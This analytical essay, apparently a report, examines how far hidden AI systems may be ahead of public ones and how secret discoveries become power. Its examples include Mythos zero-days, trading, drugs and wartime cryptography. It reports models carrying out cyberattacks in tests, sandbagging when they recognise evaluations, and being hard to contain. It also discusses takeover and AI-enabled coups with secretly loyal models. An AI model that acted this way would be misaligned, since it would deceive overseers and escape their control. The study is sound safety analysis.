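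An ability can also appear suddenly. According to SiliconANGLE, Mythos Preview was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, which Anthropic's earlier models could not do at all. Someone who wanted secret discoveries in one science would have little reason to improve a model's performance in law or translation. An assessor should therefore compare systems in the field where the suspicious result appeared and treat a general index as background.

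### How a risk report can mislead

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in the August report. Misalignment here means, roughly, a model reasoning or acting in ways that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Xataka reports that Anthropic did not find Model 2 worse aligned than Mythos 5 when it approved Model 2 for internal use. Because the rating is a judgement about danger, an assessor cannot use it to work out how far hidden models are ahead of public ones.

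A company also chooses what to include. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review part of the report. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the review described the report as mostly candid but criticized it for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it, which is to its credit, but a review by a company's own product does not replace an independent one.

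Even an honest developer can underestimate a model. Anthropic warned that models may recognise when they are being tested and perform below their real ability (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). People could also instruct a model to underperform. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high score.

Outside reviewers help, but how much depends on their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also received extensive non-public data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models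 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own.

This disagreement matters because AI that speeds up research can widen a lead. Anthropic said that AI had significantly accelerated its research but had not doubled its pace. If AI had made research 1.5 times as fast, four months of internal work would produce as much progress as six months at the old pace, and a competitor without similar help would fall two months further behind. Anthropic's main competitors have strong models too, so its advantage over them would grow more slowly, if at all.

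### Are companies trying to seem ahead?

A company with a reputation for being ahead can attract investors, customers and staff more easily. Internal Anthropic documents that leaked in March 2026 included a draft announcement of Mythos, which described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it was no more candid than an ordinary announcement.

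The claim became more credible when Anthropic gave other organisations access to the model so that they could fix their software. *Claude Mythos*, a post on the blog thezvi, accepts Anthropic's account partly because the company had demonstrated many bugs and won the cooperation of large technology firms. Outsiders would have quickly exposed a false claim, and claims deserve more weight when outsiders will soon be able to check them.

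Companies sometimes want to seem less advanced than they are. A developer close to a threshold in its own safety policy may prefer a low estimate of its models' capabilities, since crossing the threshold could require costly precautions. The same firm might exaggerate those capabilities to shareholders and play them down to a regulator. An assessor would learn more from comparing the two statements than from either one alone.

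### Staff accounts

Employees see systems that outsiders cannot. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that more than two dozen sources had called unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic far more powerful than the public ones. The sources also told her that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

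OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson confirmed or denied that the gap is large.

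This seems to conflict with the five or six weeks calculated for Model 2, but both could be right. The Risk Report covers models up to mid-July, and Mills published four months later, after an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The companies may have built much better models in between. Her sources may also have been thinking of particular fields, such as mathematics or cybersecurity, where the gap could be much wider than average. There is no way to convert "far more powerful" into months.

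The sources could be mistaken or unrepresentative. Alarmed staff are more likely to talk to a journalist than staff who find their work dull. Some may own shares that rise in value when their employer seems ahead. Even sincere staff find it hard to judge how much an AI system helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research also showed that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

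An assessor who can interview staff should ask for a particular task that the new model completed last week and the released one could not, because a general question such as "Is the new model much better?" invites an opinion. The assessor should also ask for the date, the number of attempts and the logs. Someone can then give the same task to the released model to check the claim.

### Results that no public model can reproduce

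A result can provide evidence of a lead even when assessors have no access to the system that produced it. They give the best public models the same problem and tools, and see whether any can solve it. If a public model fails 100 independent attempts, its chance of success on each one is probably below 3 per cent (the usual rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of attempts). Assessors repeat the test with each new public model. The time between the hidden system's success and the first public success is an estimate of the lead in that field.

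Differences in budget and human help can distort comparisons between hidden and public systems. If an assessor spends $500 on a public model and it fails at something like OpenAI's $15 million Millennium Prize work, the smaller budget may explain the failure. For the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge contributed ideas that a public model working alone would not have.

Once a proof is public, developers may include it in their training data, and a later model could reproduce it from memory. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so its training data should not include a proof published in November. Assessors cannot assume this of models trained later, so they should run the test soon after a result appears and keep access to older models. They also need to block the model's internet access so that it cannot look up the proof.

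Companies also announce their successes but rarely their failures. A single spectacular proof might come from a system that solves most problems of that kind, or from one that succeeded once in a thousand attempts. Only the first case would suggest a broad lead, and telling the two apart requires a record of the attempts.

For mid-July 2026, it seems reasonable to estimate that Anthropic's hidden systems were one to three months ahead of public ones in general ability, and further ahead in AI research by an unknown amount. Four or five news articles about the Risk Report add little support for this estimate, because they all repeat one company's document. By late November the lead was probably longer, at least in mathematics, but there is not enough public evidence to put a number on it.

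### Governments and Chinese laboratories

These methods work much less well for governments. A secret state laboratory has no release dates to compare and publishes no risk reports, and state secrecy covers its staff and results.

The better-documented possibility is that a government uses a model that a company has withheld from the public. Journalists have reported that the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, uses Anthropic's Mythos. This would give the agency no lead over Anthropic, which has the same model and perhaps a better one. It could give the agency an advantage over other governments, especially in finding software flaws. The agency could also combine the model with secret data that Anthropic has never seen. The public does not know how much the agency has gained.

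Relations between Anthropic and the US government were also strained. In April 2026, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was trying to help the government repair its systems while the government was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. So even if one agency reportedly has access, the rest of the government may not, and the arrangement may not last.

Even less is public about hidden systems in China. Several Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, which makes those models unusually easy to test but gives no information about anything the laboratories keep back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that examined the risks from AI agents used inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese company did.

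Comparisons between the two countries' public models can therefore overstate or understate the real gap. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one. If an American company has two months of unreleased progress and the Chinese laboratories have none, the real gap is eight months. If a Chinese laboratory is also hiding eight months of progress, there is no gap.

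## Tracing how secret discoveries turn into power

A lead of two or three months could be far more valuable in one field than in another, depending largely on how much work remains after the AI produces a result. A formula or a software flaw gives its owner no advantage until somebody uses it. Some results can be used within hours with only a computer. Others require a factory, a regulator's approval or the cooperation of thousands of people, and a better AI may do little to speed up these steps.

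| Route | Steps after the discovery | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | Confirm the flaw, make it usable, reach a target, exploit the access | Reaching valuable targets and using what is there |
| Military and industrial technology | Make samples, test them, design a product, manufacture it, train its users | Long tests and manufacture |
| Markets | Test the pattern on past prices, then trade on it | Trading enough without moving the price |
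| Commercial science | Laboratory work, trials, approval, sale | Trials, in the case of medicines |
| Faster AI research | Try the idea on a small scale, train a model, put it to work on the next idea | Experiments that need scarce compute |
| Intelligence and persuasion | Gather information or reach an audience, then get people to act | Getting people to act |

Markets and commercial science are really one route, since both lead to money, but their slowest steps have nothing in common.

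### A software flaw can be useful within days

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as reading files or taking control of the machine. If the software's developers do not know about it, specialists call it a zero-day.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

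The search took little money or skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that turning a discovered flaw into a usable exploit had always slowed attackers.

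Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. An organisation could therefore acquire a powerful means of attack while trying to make a model better at coding.

Anthropic chose to use the model for defence. Project Glasswing gave access to organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws before anyone else had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June, it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since October, qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

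In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical in those projects and confirmed the rating for 1,094 (62 per cent).

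Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

Suppose an intelligence agency had built this model and told nobody. It would have had thousands of possible ways into its rivals' computers, and the rivals would have had no warning or patches. It could have read diplomatic messages, copied weapon designs or prepared to switch off power stations. A company with the model could have stolen its competitors' research, though that would be a crime nearly everywhere. A secretive user also avoids the work that held up the Glasswing partners, because it does not need to repair anything and can ignore every flaw except the few that give it useful access.

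OpenAI discovered a serious flaw, dating from 2014, in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The discovery suggests how valuable such a secret might be. According to IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*, American agencies including the NSA and FBI told users to patch their systems or take them offline. The agencies could give that advice only because OpenAI had disclosed the flaw.

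Keeping a software flaw secret also leaves the holder's own side exposed. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. The method for exploiting it leaked in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks Anthropic has exaggerated the danger. His article *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November but only 217 marked as fixed. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves maintainers to check the findings. This is a good reason to discount the headline totals.

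Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. That is weaker evidence, because he could count only disclosed flaws, and a secretive holder would be using undisclosed ones.

### A new material takes years

Suppose a defence ministry's secret AI makes two discoveries on the same day. One is a flaw in a rival's email software. The other is the recipe for an alloy that would let jet engines run hotter and so produce more thrust.

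By Tuesday, technicians have confirmed the flaw on their own copy of the software, and by the following Monday the ministry may be reading the rival's mail. The metallurgists are still waiting for ingredients. Once they have made a sample, they must test how it ages. Hot metal slowly stretches under load, a process called creep, and a 10,000-hour creep test takes almost fourteen months no matter who designed the alloy. Raising the temperature shortens the test, but the engineers must then assume the metal would fail in the same way at normal operating temperatures.

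If the alloy passes, the ministry has to learn to cast it without defects, run it in test engines, build a production line and fit the new engines to aircraft. The White House's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) estimated that a new class of material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. AI can shorten the research, and simulations can replace some tests. But if finding the recipe normally takes five of fifteen years, an AI that finds it overnight still leaves ten years of development and testing.

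The history of stealth aircraft suggests how long a determined state might need to turn a discovery into a weapon when it already has the materials. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how an object's edges scatter radio waves. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Lockheed, used the method to design a plane that radar could barely detect. Lockheed flew a test aircraft in 1977, and the F-117 entered service in 1983. The US government did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988.

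It took eight years to turn a useful calculation into a weapon, the F-117, even with a large budget and little public scrutiny. The F-117 also shows that something made in a factory can stay secret. The government hid a squadron of them for five years, although many more people had to know about it than would need to know about a flaw in email software.

Some military discoveries can be used without manufacturing anything. If a navy found a better way to pick out a submarine's sound from recordings it already collects, it could send the method to its ships as a software update. An assessor should therefore ask what someone would have to build before using a discovery, rather than assume that every military use takes a long time.

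### Trading profits and new medicines

Someone who can predict prices needs no customers, and no approval beyond what any trader needs. The main limit is that large orders move the price. Traders often estimate this effect with the square-root law:

*I* ≈ *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *I* is how far an order pushes the price, *σ* is how much the price typically moves in a day, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the normal daily volume. Suppose a hidden AI predicts that a share will rise by 0.5 per cent, and the share typically moves 2 per cent a day. An order for 1 per cent of the daily volume pushes the price up by about 0.2 per cent, which leaves more than half the gain. An order for 6.25 per cent pushes it up by the full 0.5 per cent and leaves roughly no gain. To earn more, the AI's owner has to find more patterns or trade in more markets.

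Even so, the sums can be large. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) says that the Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, earned about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 while keeping its methods secret. The fund also limited its size. Renaissance earned these returns with mathematicians and the computers of the time, so extraordinary trading profits do not imply a hidden frontier model.

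Commercial science is much slower. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes how AI companies, which sell tools to accountants but don't do accounting, have begun to do scientific work themselves. Its main commercial example is Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded as an offshoot of Google DeepMind. Isomorphic uses AI to design treatments for cancer, heart disease and immune conditions, and has 17 candidate molecules under development. It expects to make money as pharmaceutical companies turn them into medicines.

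Those companies will need years of trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, studied drug development from 2011 to 2020 and found that 7.9 per cent of drugs entering human trials eventually won approval, after an average of 10.5 years. If all 17 of Isomorphic's molecules entered trials and did no better than average, about 1.3 (17 × 0.079) would be expected to win approval, with roughly a one in four chance that none would. Isomorphic hopes that AI will improve those odds, but testing a molecule's safety in patients will still take time.

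A drug company could hide that an AI had designed a molecule, but not the molecule itself. Regulators see the trial data, doctors and patients know about the trial, and patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. The company could skip the patent to keep its secret, but then a competitor could copy the drug.

### Using AI to speed up AI research

Hindustan Times suggests that AI companies probably do science mainly to improve their models. Mathematics is especially useful because a computer can check a formal proof and reward the model automatically. Some have speculated that OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results were a by-product of training. If so, the improved model may be the most valuable product of that work.

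This route favours a hidden project because, as Stix and colleagues warned, a company can use each model to improve the next without releasing any of them. No customer or regulator has to approve the result. Running experiments is usually the slowest step, since testing even a very good idea requires compute.

Current measurements show a real but limited speed-up, with no sustained doubling at Anthropic by the time of its August Risk Report. This may seem surprising when a model can write code so much faster than a person, but a simple formula explains it. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

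1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes half of the researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to ask for timed comparisons.

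In an August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They based this on two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Because there were only two cases and the agents did not use the strongest unreleased models, the findings are only a rough guide to what a hidden system could do.

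Progress could still take off if AI came to do all of the research, depending on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the number of chips is fixed and doubling efficiency doubles the research the AI can do, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before.

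- With *r* = 2, a first doubling in six months leads to a second in just over four and a third in three.
- With *r* = 0.5, the first doubling takes six months, the second a year and the third two years.

At *r* = 1 the pace stays constant. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to say which case applies, and the formula leaves out the compute that experiments need. If each new idea requires a bigger experiment, progress will slow down sooner.

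### Intelligence and persuasion

Spy agencies collect far more than their staff can read. A hidden AI could translate intercepted messages, connect names across millions of records and detect that a rival was moving troops. This could take only hours, because the agency already has the data and the computers.

Decision-makers then have to believe the analysis and act on it. Stalin received many warnings of the German invasion of June 1941 and dismissed them. Acting on intelligence can also reveal its source. British codebreakers read many German messages during the Second World War, but commanders sometimes did not act on them unless the Germans could believe the information came from elsewhere. Keeping an intelligence advantage secret therefore reduces its value.

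A lead in general AI ability may matter less for persuasion than expected. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Both had more effect than making the model larger. Someone who trains an ordinary model to persuade could therefore gain much of the advantage that a more capable, secret model might give its owner.

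The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a persuader outside an experiment first has to get people's attention. A campaign aimed at millions of people could be noticed by any of them. Influencing a single minister through an adviser who relies on AI would be much easier to hide.

### Bostrom's argument for a decisive advantage

Each of these routes has a slow step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern is that one system could pursue them all at once and overcome the obstacles. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he calls a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others a decisive strategic advantage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

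1. Machines can come to exceed people in every skill that brings power, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and invention.
2. As AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress could speed up so much that a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months.
3. The leading project's closest rival is usually a few months to a few years behind. If the jump takes less time than that, the leader will complete it alone.
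4. A system that far ahead could turn its abilities into control of the physical world, for example by making money, breaking into computers, recruiting people and designing weapons.
5. Whoever controls it would use the advantage to stop anyone else catching up.

Bostrom presents this as a possibility that depends on how fast the jump happens. If it took decades, he would expect several projects to make the jump at about the same time.

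The third premise compares a lead with the time the jump takes, because the length of a lead alone does not show whether it is decisive. A three-month lead could be decisive if the jump took three weeks, but would mean very little if it took three years. The second premise holds only if AI can do nearly all of the research and ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. On the public evidence, AI could not yet do that much of the research in mid-2026, and nobody knows how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find.

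The fourth premise conflicts with the creep test and the drug trial, which take time however clever the designer is. Bostrom's defenders can reply that a much more capable system would avoid slow routes, perhaps by taking control of other people's factories and bank accounts through their computers. Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities so quickly that this reply is harder to dismiss than it was in 2014. But dominating a nuclear-armed state would also require disabling its weapons, and governments take care to keep those off public networks.

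The history of atomic weapons is somewhat reassuring on the fifth premise. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to prevent others from getting any. Bostrom suggests that people hold back in such situations partly because they are unsure of success and disagree among themselves, but that a superintelligent system might have fewer doubts and no internal opposition.

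### How a small group could seize one country

Taking over a single state requires much less than dominating the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, points out that anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the state running. These helpers can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate, but their refusal would matter less if AI could do their jobs.

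The report describes several ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems personally loyal to them. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would pass to every army or ministry that used the model. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, cyberattack and weapons design.

Exclusive access is the danger closest to covert use. If a company's chief executive and a few colleagues controlled a model far better than any the public can buy, they could use thousands of copies to find officials who might be bribed, predict how the courts and the army would respond, and break into military communications. The people who would normally resist them would have only weaker models and might not know what they were facing. A head of government could do the same with a company's help,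 and would already have legal authority over the army.

The steps in this chain are plausible, but no one has yet carried out such a coup. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) does not promise a bureaucracy that can do without people. If they are right, a leader could not replace the civil service with AI. But plotters with exclusive access to advanced AI could still use it for planning and rely on a few loyal army units. Secret loyalties in AI systems would take time to spread, because an army would first have to adopt the system and trust it with important decisions.

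### The case that change will be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known general reply to fears of sudden power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. It distinguishes between inventing a method, developing useful products and spreading those products through society, and different constraints limit how fast each stage can go. Factory owners, for example, got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around them.

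They cite AI tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which often fail in real hospitals. According to Prospect magazine's account of their work, self-driving cars took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan said that so many things have to go right before a more capable model changes the economy that the process will take decades.

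Surveys from around the start of 2026 also support this. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports that 80 per cent of firms in one large survey saw no effect from AI on their productivity or employment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the uptake of AI "surprisingly slow".

These delays matter less to a secret user, such as a trading desk or a spy agency, that can apply a result itself without waiting for most firms to adopt it. Such a user can also tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in a hospital, because an attack that works one time in ten may still be worth making. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* cites Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. This also applies to covert use, though deployment may involve only a dozen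 people in one building.

The argument that slow adoption limits the power of secret discoveries therefore applies better to a drug or alloy than to a software flaw. The Glasswing figures fit this distinction. Finding flaws took weeks, but repairing them depended on overworked people in hundreds of separate projects, and an attacker benefits from that delay.

### Which routes reward secrecy

Secrecy matters most for software vulnerabilities, because a flaw loses nearly all its value once the target learns about it and installs a patch. Trading patterns also lose their value when competitors discover them and trade on them until the profit disappears. Intelligence also depends on the target not knowing about it. In AI research, a company can use its methods internally without telling anyone, whereas publishing them would help its rivals. Its need for compute is the thing most likely to attract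 attention.

To earn money from a new medicine or industrial material, its owner must sell it, and buyers and regulators will want to test it. This makes the discovery at least partly public. The owner can still hide the AI that found it, so the public may see the product without suspecting how it was discovered. Mass persuasion is also visible to its audience, though people may not know who is behind it.

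Weapons fall in between. A state can build them secretly, as the F-117 shows, but this takes more people, money and sites than a software attack. The state may also want to reveal a weapon eventually, because a weapon deters only those who know it exists.

An actor can combine these routes. Profits from secret trading could pay for more chips, and stolen designs could shorten the work on a new engine. So a project that begins entirely on computers may become easier to detect as its owner tries to do more with it.

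## Estimating how long a secret advantage lasts

Some secrets last for weeks and others for decades, and an assessor needs to know which is more likely. A year-long investigation into a hidden trading pattern will finish too late to matter if competitors will probably spot the pattern within a month. But if a weapon design could stay secret for ten years, the assessor has time to investigate properly and a strong reason to do so.

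### Four ways a secret ends

The most familiar way for a secret advantage to end is independent rediscovery, when someone else reaches the same result without access to the secret. This happens often in science because several groups tend to work on the same problem. Alessandro Masullo had a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge announced his, and the Copenhagen group was already studying the enzyme system that Claude helped to find.

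The second is theft, in which a rival breaks into the owner's computers or recruits someone inside. A rival who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, rather than a single result. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights, even though they may fill terabytes.

Insiders can also leak a secret, by accident or because they think people should know. The risk grows with the number of people involved. If each of 400 staff has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in any given month, a leak will happen about every 25 months on average. With 40 staff, the average rises to more than twenty years.

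Finally, an owner can expose a secret by using it. For example, a navy whose supply ships keep getting sunk will eventually investigate how the enemy finds them.

A public leak usually ends the owner's advantage over everyone, while a theft ends only the advantage over the thief. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, so the owner may go on believing that nobody else knows the secret.

### A simple model

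Suppose each of these events has a constant chance of happening each month. If an event takes 12 months on average, its rate is 1/12 per month. If the events are also independent of one another, the rates add up, and the secret lasts on average:

Expected duration = 1 ÷ (sum of the monthly rates)

In one invented case, an owner has three rivals who would each take 12 months on average to make the same discovery, and expects a leak every 24 months:

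3/12 + 1/24 = 7/24 per month, so the expected duration is 24/7, or about 3.4 months

In another, there is a single rival who would take 36 months, and the leak rate is the same:

1/36 + 1/24 = 5/72 per month, so the expected duration is 72/5, or 14.4 months

The estimate is only 3.4 months because the owner loses the advantage as soon as any one of the four events happens. The first of several events tends to come early, even when each one is unlikely to happen that soon.

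The model can also be used to estimate how the advantage is most likely to end. With three fast rivals, one of them has a six in seven chance of catching up before the secret leaks. With one slow rival, the leak has a 60 per cent chance of coming first, so an assessor would do better to talk to staff than to wait for a competitor's announcement.

Individual secrets can last much longer or shorter than average. The chance that a secret lasts at least *t* months is *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* is the combined rate. With three rivals, half of secrets end within 2.4 months and only 3 per cent last a year. With one slow rival, about 43 per cent last a year.

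An assessor will usually have to guess the rates. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should average the durations, which gives 8.9 months. Averaging the rates and then dividing gives 5.5 months, which is too low.

### When rivals use similar AI

The model treats the rivals as independent, but they may all be using the same AI system or very similar ones, in which case they may all solve the problem at about the same time or all fail. Three such rivals are less of a threat than three who work in different ways. In the extreme case they count as one, and the expected duration rises from 3.4 months to 8 (1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 per month).

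Similarity among rivals therefore makes a secret last longer than the model predicts, if 12 months is the right estimate for each rival. That estimate is probably too long if the owner's AI is similar to theirs, because the owner's success shows that this kind of AI can make the discovery, and a rival who asks the same question may get the same answer quickly. If each rival needs only two months on average, the secret lasts at most two months on average, even if all three count as one rival.

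The shortening is probably the larger effect when everyone can use the same models. If the secret's owner has a much better model, rivals may make no progress until they get a comparable one, and then all succeed within weeks of one another.

The other events aren't independent either. A leak that reveals only that a discovery exists can speed up rediscovery, because rivals then know the problem can be solved.

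### Two secrets in cryptography

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography years before anyone published it. Until then, people exchanging secret messages had to share a key beforehand, and distributing keys was a serious burden for the armed forces. In a public-key system, the recipient gives everyone a key for locking messages and keeps a different key for unlocking them.

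James Ellis, who had the idea of non-secret encryption, describes its development in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He proved it was possible in an internal report in January 1970. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which relied on the difficulty of working out which two large primes someone had multiplied together. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known as RSA.

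GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for about six years and Cocks's method for less than three and a half. It did not reveal its earlier discoveries until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, but for the last twenty years before that it was hiding only that it had been first. An assessor who used the official announcement to date the end of the advantage would place it two decades too late.

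GCHQ also gained little from its lead. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that the agency seriously considered using his method but correctly decided it was too expensive at the time. Ellis admits that his colleagues had not anticipated the schemes that outsiders published based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about choosing numbers that add up to a given total, though those schemes proved weak.

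Differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences change. Comparing the two messages in a pair cancels out the unknown key, and patterns in the results gradually reveal it.

Don Coppersmith helped IBM design the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. As Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons for the design secret, because the method worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American advantage in cryptography.

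Outsiders rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened DES in 1989 without explaining it, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed. The secret had lasted about 16 years. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith waited until after they had published to confirm that his team had known about the method. They asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, and he refused to answer, which suggests that an owner who admits to an old secret may still be keeping a newer one.

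These cases show how hard it is to choose a rate. Both secrets came from the same field in the same decade, yet one lasted nearly five times as long as the other. The model could produce either duration with the right inputs, but nobody in 1974 could have known those inputs. Known cases also leave out secrets nobody has uncovered, so the typical secret may last longer than the known ones did.

### The atomic bomb

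The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a little over four years later. Espionage shortened the gap. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that design.

The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that spies had brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies. If so, espionage shortened the American lead from perhaps six or seven years to four.

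Fuchs was both an insider and a spy, so an assessor using the model should count someone like him under either theft or leaks, but not both. His case also shows that an advantage can last for years after the secret is lost. Soviet scientists had the design in 1945 but still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole knowledge of a software flaw could catch up within days.

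Using the bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 also revealed to every government that atomic weapons worked, which no outsider could have been certain of before. Two weeks later, Stalin put a special committee in charge of the Soviet project.

All this happened despite strict security. AI Frontiers reports that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and that the FBI checked their backgrounds. Staff at Los Alamos lived in an isolated town where the authorities monitored their communications. A hidden AI project could employ far fewer people, which would reduce the risk of leaks. But its most valuable asset would be a file that someone could copy, and AI engineers who dislike isolation can easily find work elsewhere.

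### How the Allies used decrypted messages

From 1940 until the end of the Second World War, British codebreakers and their allies read large numbers of German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. To protect this source, Allied commanders limited who saw the decrypts and how recipients could use them.

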